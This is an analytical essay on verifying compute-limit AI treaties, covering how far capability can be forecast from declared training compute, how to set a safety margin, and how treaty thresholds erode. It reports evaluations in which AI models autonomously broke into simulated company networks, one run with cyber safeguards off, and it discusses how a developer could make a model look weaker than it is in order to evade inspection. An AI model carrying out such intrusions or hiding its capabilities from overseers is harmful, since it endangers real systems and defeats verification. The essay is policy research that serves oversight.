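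Direct testing doesn't locate X precisely either. On the 32-step attack, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newer version also solved, in 3 of 10 attempts, an industrial control system test that no earlier model had passed.

### How often a task follows a curve

If most tasks followed a simple curve, even a steep one, the analyst could fit it to weaker models' scores and estimate X in advance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models' scores with their pretraining loss on 46 tasks from an earlier project. On 18 tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. As loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily or showed no trend.

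Small changes to a test could also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another that set up the questions differently. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task.

These models had at most a few billion parameters, and some tasks may have shown no trend only because all the models were bad at them. So 39% is a poor estimate of how many dangerous abilities would be predictable at 10^25 FLOP. Lourie and his co-authors also acknowledge that better methods of fitting and measurement may make more tasks predictable. Still, an analyst can't assume that a dangerous skill will follow a curve just because general capability does.

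*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their size and design differ. An inspector could therefore avoid extrapolating by using the reference recipe to train a model to the same loss as the rival's, then testing it for each dangerous capability. With a K of 3, training that model would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the treaty allows.

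But the rival's data is secret, and Patel and Han found that data accounted for most of the recent gains in pretraining. The twin is therefore least reliable when the rival raised its K by finding better data. Different post-training could make the two models differ even more.

Govind Pimpale and colleagues (2025) had some success in forecasting the performance of agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. They tried six methods on past models, then forecast early-2026 scores on a test of fixing real software bugs. They expected 55% from an ordinary agent and 85% from one whose developers had got the most out of the model. By December 2025 the best score was around 81%, close to the higher forecast. However, the method they chose started from a model's release date, not its compute. And the 30-point gap between the forecasts came from how well developers would use the model, which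 a declaration of training FLOP doesn't reveal.

Other researchers predict a model's performance on one task from its results on different tasks. *Agent Psychometrics* adds details of each coding problem, such as its description and its tests, to the kind of statistical model behind the Epoch index. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* uses simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability to predict scores on complex software work, and reports promising early results. Both approaches need test results, so they would help an inspector who could run the rival's model but not an analyst who has only C and K.

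### A simulated network that went from safe to broken

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which built the 32-step attack, has since made a much harder test called Zero Energy. It simulates a well-secured company network with no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

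*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another model had succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. That result puts the model's underlying success rate above 76%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs and cut the median cost from $429 to $168. The institute had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the test to go unsolved for much longer.

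The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra ran with its cyber safeguards off, faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error. A defended network might have stopped it. But the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was real, and other tests of the same two models show how uneven it was. The security company Irregular ran several for OpenAI, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results below the first row:

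| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | never succeeded | succeeded in every completed run |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest group of those attacks | none | none |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Schaeffer and his co-authors would expect much of this pattern. Scores averaged over many tasks rose moderately, while success on one long task went from never to always. Their explanation doesn't cover evasion, which hardly changed. If general capability determined every cyber skill, an improvement large enough to defeat Zero Energy should probably have moved evasion by more than one point.

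The result shows that an analyst who found one model harmless on this task would have learned little about the next one. It isn't evidence that a small increase in effective compute is enough to produce a dangerous ability, because outsiders can't tell how much the two models differed in effective compute without OpenAI's figures. GPT-6 Astra may also have had more training in cybersecurity.

OpenAI knew its own compute and could measure its own K, so it was in a much better position than any treaty analyst. It still had to test GPT-6 Astra to find out how dangerous the model was. After preliminary tests in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected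 critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

### Abilities at a given loss

OpenAI has also linked a few abilities to the pretraining loss at which they appeared. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI made these links after seeing what the models could do. Mowshowitz reports a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

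Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but adds "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the rate METR has measured since February 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

Pachocki's uncertainty is a serious problem for calculating X for a named danger. It matters less for his own proposal, that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Even a developer who doesn't know what will appear at 0.70 can stop before it because something important is likely to appear there.

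### Training for one skill

A developer can also lower X for a chosen skill by training on the right data. In 2022, Google gave its PaLM language models extra training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and called the results Minerva. The smallest Minerva model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion, scored 8.8%. By the 6 × P × D formula, the Minerva model had used about a fiftieth as much compute.

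So on competition mathematics, Minerva's K was more than 50, measured against PaLM. Its general K was much lower, since an 8-billion-parameter model from 2022 was much worse than the largest PaLM at most other tasks. In effect, a developer has a separate K for each skill. A rival with a general K of 3 might have a K of 150 for network attacks if specialised data helped there as much as mathematical text helped Minerva.

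The gain would usually be smaller today, because public recipes already include plenty of mathematics and code. Dangerous biology may be an exception, because some developers filter it out. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about that subject and no worse on unrelated tests. If the reference recipe filtered its data this way, X measured on the reference model would be far too high for a rival that left the text in.

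Specialised training needs little compute. One per cent of the rival's declared run, 10^23 FLOP, is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens of specialised text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would limit post-training of existing models to the same amount. The 2023 US executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

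A general score such as the Epoch index won't reveal any of this if none of its benchmarks tests the skill. A developer might also try to make a model look weaker than it is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to worsen a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotage on a known dataset would be simple, but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

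### Limiting general capability instead

A treaty can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding a level of general capability, as the treaty in the running example does. Average scores rise more smoothly than scores on single tasks. Suppose a thousand tasks each go from impossible to easy at a different threshold of effective compute. A model's average score is the share of tasks whose threshold it has passed, so the average rises steadily even though the score on each task jumps. Owen's errors of 6 points for the average and 18 points for single tasks are consistent with this.

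Some dangerous capabilities also seem to emerge with general progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the AI Security Institute saw this as a sign that recent cyber gains weren't limited to one family of models. If two companies reach the same skill at about the same time, general progress is a more likely cause than one company's special data, though both could have trained their models for cybersecurity.

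How well a general limit works depends on the danger. Automating AI research takes a wide range of skills, so general capability should track it fairly well, and METR's index of skills relevant to such research has risen without a sudden break in 2026. The ability to break into networks is narrower, and Zero Energy shows how quickly it can change. Biological weapons are the hardest case because even the outcome is difficult to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out their models substantially helping novices. If a developer can't settle that question even with the finished model, nobody can reliably predict the danger from effective compute.

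A limit on general capability still has to be low enough to exclude the dangers that led governments to sign the treaty. Drafters could test models of increasing capability and set the limit below the weakest one that shows a dangerous ability. They would need to leave a margin, because the next developer might reach the same ability with less general capability. They would also need a separate rule for specialised training, because a narrow model could have the ability at almost any general score.

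## Computing the ceiling and choosing the margin

To put a ceiling on the capability of a rival that has declared 10^25 FLOP, the analyst must choose a single safety margin, M. K is the product of several uncertain factors, so the analyst must estimate each factor, combine the estimates and decide how large a chance of error to accept. With the same inputs, defensible rules for combining the estimates give values of M from 93 to 4,800, and the rival breaks the treaty if K reaches 100.

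Toxicologists have multiplied uncertain safety factors since the 1950s. To set a safe dose for people, they take a dose that doesn't harm animals and divide it by 10, because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes several ways to combine such factors, and these methods also work for K.

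### The arithmetic

The analyst begins by writing K as a product in which each gain appears only once:

K = typical K × hidden lead × post-training × distillation and data.

The typical K is 3 after one year. It already reflects what a typical developer does on the other three factors, so each of those has a median of 1 and measures how far the rival departs from typical. The hidden lead covers only pretraining methods here, because the other two factors cover secret post-training and secret data.

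Each factor then needs an upper value. Suppose the analyst gives each factor a 5% chance of exceeding its upper value, which is 10 for the hidden lead, 10 for post-training, and 3 for distillation and data. Since the factors multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms.

| Factor | Median | 95th percentile | Logarithm (base 10) | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden lead | 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
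| Post-training | 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Distillation and data | 1 | 3 | 0.477 | 0.228 |
| Total | | | 2.477 | 2.228 |

The simplest rule is to multiply the worst cases, which gives 10 × 10 × 3 = 300. M is then 3 × 300 = 900, and the ceiling on effective compute is 9 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the treaty's limit.

But a rival would need a lot of luck to reach all three upper values at once. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three exceed them is 1 in 8,000. EFSA's method for this case treats each factor as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. When independent bell curves add, their variances add, so the analyst sums the squared logarithms and takes the square root:

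√2.228 = 1.493, and 10^1.493 = 31.

M is then 3 × 31 = 93, and the ceiling is 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP, just under the limit.

For a 99th-percentile ceiling, the analyst scales up the logarithm. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median and the 99th lies 2.326 above it, so 1.493 becomes 1.493 × 2.326 / 1.645 = 2.11. Since 10^2.11 is about 129, M is about 390 and the ceiling is 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, which is again over the limit.

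So with the same inputs, the analyst would clear the rival at the 95th percentile but not at the 99th. The chance that K exceeds 100, which is 4.7%, is more informative. The 95th-percentile result is close enough to the limit that small changes reverse it. If the typical K were 3.3 instead of 3, M would be 103. The calculation also treats the typical K as known, although published rates of progress differ widely. If the analyst allows a 5% chance that the typical K is 10 or more, and adds this as a fourth independent factor, M rises to 114.

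### When the factors move together

The figure of 93 assumes independence, which nobody has tested for K. Toxicologists have the same problem. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* reports that they generally assume their factors are independent and consider this assumption cautious enough.

For K, it probably isn't cautious enough. A developer with excellent researchers is likely to be good at both pretraining and post-training, and a rival that wants forbidden capability from a permitted run will try to improve every factor at once. AI systems that speed up research could also raise all the factors together. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck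 that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Other influences would instead make the factors negatively correlated and lower M. A rival has a limited number of researchers, and those who work on pretraining can't spend the same hours on reinforcement learning. A developer that depends on copying a stronger model may have few secrets of its own.

The next table shows what happens if each pair of factors has the same correlation, measured on their logarithms.

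| Correlation | M at the 95th percentile | M at the 99th percentile | Chance that K exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 390 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 210 | 1,200 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 330 | 2,300 | 11% |
| 1 | 900 | 9,600 | 16% |

A correlation of just 0.03 between the factors raises the 95th-percentile margin above 100. With perfect correlation, the factors all reach their 95th percentiles together, so the margin is 900, the same as multiplying the worst cases.

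A more cautious assumption than perfect correlation is that a rival never exceeds more than one of its upper values at a time. In 5% of cases the hidden lead is above 10, in a different 5% the post-training factor is above 10, and in another 5% the factor for distillation and data is above 3. Some factor is then above its upper value in 15% of cases, and an extreme value of any one of them might take the product past 300. This is the basis of what EFSA calls probability bounds analysis, in which the analyst adds the tail probabilities. However the factors are related, the chance that K exceeds 900 is at most 15%, so multiplying the 95th percentiles guarantees only 85% confidence.

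To guarantee 95% however the factors depend on one another, the analyst could allow each factor a tail of 1.67% instead of 5%. If the factors are lognormal, their upper values rise to about 20, 20 and 4, and M comes to about 4,800.

The difference between the rules can be much smaller. EFSA tried both on the worst-case exposure of one-year-olds to melamine, an industrial chemical, in chocolate made with contaminated milk powder. The exposure depended on four uncertain quantities. Adding the tails let the assessors say with at least 90% confidence that it was no more than 18.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Treating the quantities as independent lognormals gave a 90% figure of 13.2. The rules differ far more for K because the uncertainty in its factors is tenfold, while the melamine inputs were uncertain by a few tens of per cent at most.

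Apart from any correlation, the gains may also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold when combined, and they shrank their other estimates in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale. The same adjustment would cut the 300 in the running example to 46 and the worst-case M to about 140. An analyst shouldn't count on this reduction, because the experiment tested small changes to pretraining, and no comparable experiment has measured how a secret pretraining method combines with better reinforcement learning.

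### The evidence for the upper values

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) may report the largest published lead in compute efficiency over public methods. Magic, a company that builds coding models, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. It measured loss on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems, all of which it kept out of its training data. Its advantage over four open models ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold. Magic attributes the result to tens of changes to the model design, optimizer, training objective and data, made over years.

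An analyst who had put the 95th percentile of the hidden lead at 10 would need to reconsider that value. If it were 50, with everything else unchanged and independent, M would be 320. But some of Magic's gain came from data, which has its own factor in the calculation, and the size of its lead also depends on which model it is compared with. Magic's advantage over Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was between 31-fold and 58-fold, and Magic estimates that the newer Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Its lead over K3 would therefore be roughly 12-fold to 23-fold. Even an upper value of 12 would give an M of 106.

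The analyst can't estimate the 95th percentile from one company's result. Magic published because the result was impressive, and the analyst doesn't know how many other developers tried and did worse. An upper value of 10 may still be reasonable if Magic is the best of hundreds, but it is far too low if several other companies have similar methods and haven't published them. The upper value for post-training is also questionable, because OpenAI's gain between GPT-4o and o3 was equivalent to about 250 times as much training compute, 25 times the value assumed here.

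Evidence becomes scarcer further into the tail. In another EFSA exercise, *Pilot study on uncertainty analysis in EFSA Reasoned Opinions*, an assessor had to put upper limits on the average share of cauliflower that people eat raw. The assessor gave 30% as the 97.5th percentile and 40% as the 99th, but declined to give a 99.9th because they had low confidence in any estimate. A hostile state's secret methods are less well studied than vegetable consumption, so an analyst estimating K should be at least as ready to decline to give extreme percentiles.

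Software will still produce a 99.9th percentile for K if someone asks for one, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose the analyst keeps the 95th-percentile margin at 93 and replaces the bell curve with a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails. Statisticians use it when they have had to estimate the spread from only a few observations. For five observations, the results are:

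| Percentile | M with a bell curve | M with a Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 93 | 93 |
| 99th | 390 | 1,300 |
| 99.9th | 1,900 | over 300,000 |

Data on K can't distinguish between these two shapes, because they differ mainly where there are almost no observations. EFSA's lognormal approximation for melamine worked very well at moderately high percentiles but greatly overestimated extreme ones. For K, the error could easily be an underestimate instead.

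### Which margin to choose

| Choice | M | Ceiling on effective compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3 | 3 × 10^25 | Under the limit |
| 95th percentile, independent factors | 93 | 9.3 × 10^26 | Just under |
| Largest published lead | 380 | 3.8 × 10^27 | Over |
| 99th percentile, independent factors | 390 | 3.9 × 10^27 | Over |
| Multiplied worst cases | 900 | 9 × 10^27 | Over |

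The central estimate has the most evidence behind it, and two analysts are more likely to agree on it than on any more extreme figure. It is the right figure for a government that wants to know what the rival has probably built, but it can't serve as a ceiling.

Estimating a 95th percentile means judging events that happen one time in twenty, and a few dozen comparable cases would inform that judgement. The 99th is more appropriate if a single missed violation could be catastrophic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for this kind of caution by comparing the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. But the data for a 99th percentile barely exist, and a larger margin also means treating more lawful runs as possible violations.

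Multiplying the worst cases is easy to explain and check, and negotiators don't have to agree on a correlation. But the product doesn't show how cautious the margin is. M = 900 is about the 99.7th percentile if the factors are independent, and the 95th if they are perfectly correlated. Splitting one factor into two, each with its own cautious upper value, would raise the product even if we had learned nothing new about the rival. EFSA warns that multiplying such factors has little theoretical basis and can make an assessment so cautious that it relies on clearly impossible values.

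Using the largest multiplier ever observed avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Magic's best result was 127-fold, and multiplying it by the typical K of 3 gives about 380. The analyst still has to decide what counts as an observation. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but it accumulated over the whole period, and no developer was ever that far ahead of the public at one time.

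A rival may also exceed the largest lead measured so far. If the rival is just like the n developers the analyst has measured, the chance of this is 1 in n + 1. The largest of 19 leads is therefore a 95% bound, and a 99% bound needs 99 leads. The rule is attractive because it needs no curve, but the leads must come from developers comparable to a secretive state that is trying to evade a treaty, and no such sample of 19 exists.

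The choice of percentile is only partly scientific. EFSA's guidance treats the amount of caution as a value judgement for decision-makers, who need to know how likely the true value is to exceed the ceiling and by how much. The size of the excess is easy to overlook, but a rival a hundredfold above the limit may pose a very different danger from one slightly above it, even though both count as violations. The analyst should therefore give ministers a range of percentiles with the margin for each, and ministers should decide which risk to accept before they know whether a particular rival passes.

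### How the margin grows with time

M also depends on how long ago anyone last checked. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how quickly technology forecasts go wrong. They took the cost histories of 53 improving technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing, chose many past dates, and extended the recent trend leading up to each. They then compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead, with what happened.

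The variance of the error, on a logarithmic scale, grew in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term is there because unexpected gains and setbacks accumulate. The second is there because the estimated trend is itself slightly wrong, and the error compounds each year. With m = 5, a forecast three years ahead has twice the standard error of a forecast one year ahead. When m is small, the errors follow a Student t distribution.

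Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. They fitted this relationship with two different curves. For a technology that improves threefold a year, one curve gives a yearly standard deviation of 0.54 on the natural logarithm and the other gives 0.85. Suppose inspectors measured a rival's K as exactly 1 and have seen nothing since. If K typically triples each year, and the analyst has five years of data on the trend, the 95th-percentile margins are:

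| Years since the inspection | Typical K | M, lower volatility | M, higher volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 2 | 9 | 62 | 190 |
| 3 | 27 | 340 | 1,500 |

After one year the analyst could comfortably clear a 10^25 FLOP run. After two years the result depends on which curve is right, and after three years the analyst could not clear the run under either curve. The first-year margins are below 93 because the inspection has removed any doubt about the rival's starting point.

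The table probably understates the growth. Good and bad years tend to cluster, and Farmer and Lafond found that the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts. Threefold a year is also faster than anything in their data, where DNA sequencing improved fastest, at about 2.3-fold a year. And a rival might deliberately try to beat the forecast, which wasn't a concern with the costs of solar panels.

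Trends also sometimes break. Farmer and Lafond judged that breaks in their data were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. AI has had two large breaks in less than two years: the acceleration in capability scores that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date to February 2026. If gw is right that OpenAI released two years of accumulated research at once, a rival's K could also jump in the first run after an inspection. A margin that starts at zero on inspection day and widens smoothly would miss that jump, so the analyst needs some allowance for methods the rival has already developed but hasn't yet used.

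### A ceiling with a condition

None of these methods justifies the statement that the rival cannot have reached the treaty's limit. The analyst can defend a conditional ceiling:

*The rival's model is not above the capability that the reference recipe would reach with 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP, unless K exceeds 93.*

The general claim is that the rival's capability is no higher than X unless K exceeds M, where X is the capability the reference recipe reaches with C × M FLOP. If the declaration is true, this claim follows from the definition of K, so the only thing left to dispute is whether K exceeds M. A reader who thinks a margin of 93 is too low can substitute another figure and recalculate only the ceiling.

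For a yes-or-no question about compliance, the analyst doesn't even need to choose M: the rival has complied unless K is 100 or more.

On its own, though, the conditional statement contains no information about the rival. It would be just as true with an M of 2 or an M of a million. It becomes useful when the analyst adds a probability that K exceeds M, along with the assumptions behind that probability. In the running example, the full claim is that K exceeds 93 with a probability of about 5%, if the following hold:

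1. The declaration is accurate and covers every stage of training.
2. The reference recipe includes the best public post-training of the treaty's first day, and inspectors compare models using the same tools and the same number of tokens per task.
3. A typical developer's K is 3 after one year.
4. The upper values of 10, 10 and 3 really are 95th percentiles for a rival of this kind.
5. The three factors are independent and lognormal.

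Inspectors can check the first two at least partly. The third rests on public data, and the fourth mostly on judgement. The fifth is the weakest, since a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that K exceeds 93 from 5% to about 12%. An analyst who doubts independence should report that range, not just 5%, and should date the claim, because the margin starts to go out of date as soon as it is calculated.

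## Setting a treaty threshold from the margin

An analyst starts with a declared run and works out a ceiling. Treaty negotiators have to do the calculation in reverse. They know which capability they want to forbid, and they need a trigger, the declared compute at which a run requires inspection or breaks the treaty outright. If X is the compute with which the reference recipe would reach the capability limit, the trigger is

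T = X / M.

A developer that declares less than T, and whose K is no higher than M, has less effective compute than T × M, which equals X, so its model is within the limit. In the running example X is 10^27 FLOP, and the margins calculated for one year into the treaty give these triggers:

| Choice of margin | M | Trigger | The rival's 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3 | 3.3 × 10^26 | Far below |
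| 95th percentile, independent factors | 93 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Just below |
| Multiplied worst cases | 900 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Nine times above |

A trigger has to work until somebody changes it, so M should be the margin at the end of that period. If negotiators expect to keep the same trigger for three years, and efficiency triples each year, a typical developer's K will reach 27 and the 95th-percentile margin will be about 840. The trigger would then be 1.2 × 10^24, almost as low as the worst-case figure for one year.

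The trigger also depends on what developers must count. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would include the compute used to produce the training data and to train any AI model that helped produce it, going back to the last point where a human significantly changed the material. At best, this would let the analyst drop the factor for distillation and data from M. That would raise the trigger only from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 if the factors are independent, but would triple it if their worst cases are multiplied.

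### The numbers in actual proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has some of the lowest thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, but could not post-train them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Many of those models are public, so no treaty could recall them, but inspectors might still stop anyone from improving them much.

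Scher and his co-authors chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't think those models were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thinks the frontier may be close to some dangerous abilities. It also saw reasons for a higher limit, because a low one gives up valuable uses of AI and big runs are easier to detect. It chose the lower limit out of caution, but admits that the number is still a gamble. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP was chosen for a more practical reason. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week at full speed to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident.

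Scher and colleagues write that 10^24 leaves "a buffer against algorithmic progress", but don't give its size. The buffer is threefold if measured from DeepSeek-V3. One year of threefold progress would use that up, and the institute expected the agreement to take one to two years to come into force. The distance from the threshold to the first dangerous model matters more, but it is unknown.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals for international agreements. Four of the eight focus on verification and leave the threshold open. The table shows the other four, with the EU's law for comparison.

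| Proposal or law | Prohibits runs above | Lighter requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 |
| EU AI Act | No prohibition | Safety duties above 10^25 |

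The second row is doubtful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 only as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. It does call for "a substantial safety margin", because tests of capability are imprecise, but it gives no figure either.

The other three proposals contain an implicit margin, because each sets its lower threshold 100-fold below its prohibition. If the prohibition is in the right place for ordinary methods on the treaty's first day, a developer that stays below the lower threshold, where the rules are loosest, would need a K of at least 100 to reach the forbidden capability. The hundredfold gap may just reflect a preference for round numbers, but it serves as M. After three years of threefold annual progress, it would cover only a hidden lead of less than fourfold. With tenfold annual progress,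 public methods alone would close the gap in two years. The institute's draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms.

Two works on regulation give numbers for a margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude for future improvements in post-training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that existing post-training methods can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and also recommends a buffer. But post-training is only one factor in M. With a margin of 10, the trigger in the running example would be 10^26, and a rival with a K of 11 could stay below it and still break the treaty. OpenAI's 250-fold gain between GPT-4o and o3 also suggested that post-training can let a model skip several generations, which Heim and Koessler had thought unlikely in 2024.

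### Why Europe wants to raise its threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers obligations rather than a ban. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Heim and Koessler note that the developer can also try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer loses time and money but can still release the model.

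The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", according to *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), which still gave the figure as 10^25 FLOP in July 2026. The political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The number of models covered is likely to grow quickly. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26.

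Treaty negotiators would need to lower the threshold instead, because the treaty in the running example forbids a fixed level of capability, which takes less compute to reach each year. The EU, by contrast, wants to pick out the most advanced models, which use more compute each year. Heim and Koessler say regulators may face a dilemma, because better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but a lower threshold would also cover smaller developers, for whom the rules are a heavier burden.

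### How a fixed trigger erodes

Suppose a treaty sets its trigger at 10^25 FLOP and never changes it. The middle columns of the next table show the effective compute a typical developer gets from a run of that size. The last two columns show the trigger the treaty would need to keep a 95th-percentile margin, assuming the uncertainty about hidden leads, post-training and data stays the same.

| Years | Effective compute, 3-fold a year | Effective compute, 10-fold a year | Trigger needed, 3-fold | Trigger needed, 10-fold |
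|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^22 |

After three years, a typical developer is ten times past the limit at the tenfold rate but still within it at the threefold rate. Even at the threefold rate, a rival with a fourfold hidden lead is past the limit by then.

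The number of developers who could break the treaty also grows. As better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training, more people can afford to train a model with a given capability, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) calls the access effect. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

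The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about a billion. After three years of threefold annual progress, a typical developer could match the larger run for $37 million. With tenfold annual progress, matching it would cost $1 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

The same gains also produce a performance effect, in which every developer gets a better model for its money. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead, discover new dangerous abilities first, and perhaps use their lead to defend everyone else. A treaty weakens this protection because it limits the biggest spenders to the same number of FLOP as everyone else while access keeps widening. The basic model assumes that all developers share efficiency gains equally, but Pilz and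 colleagues acknowledge that large investors may keep some advances secret, which would widen their lead.

### Keeping the trigger up to date

A treaty could schedule reductions in advance, such as dividing the trigger by three every year, so that no government could block one by refusing to agree. But the negotiators would have to choose the rate years ahead. If they planned for threefold progress a year and got tenfold, the trigger would be 37 times too high after three years.

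Reviews can adjust the limit in response to actual progress. Al Ramiah and her co-authors would have an expert panel revise it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The panel could account for public progress but not for a secret model, so the trigger would still need a margin for hidden leads. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a set interval for doing so. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months.

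Someone also needs the power to act on a review. In the institute's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Each member would have a veto, so a rival with a hidden lead could block a lower threshold aimed at its own methods.

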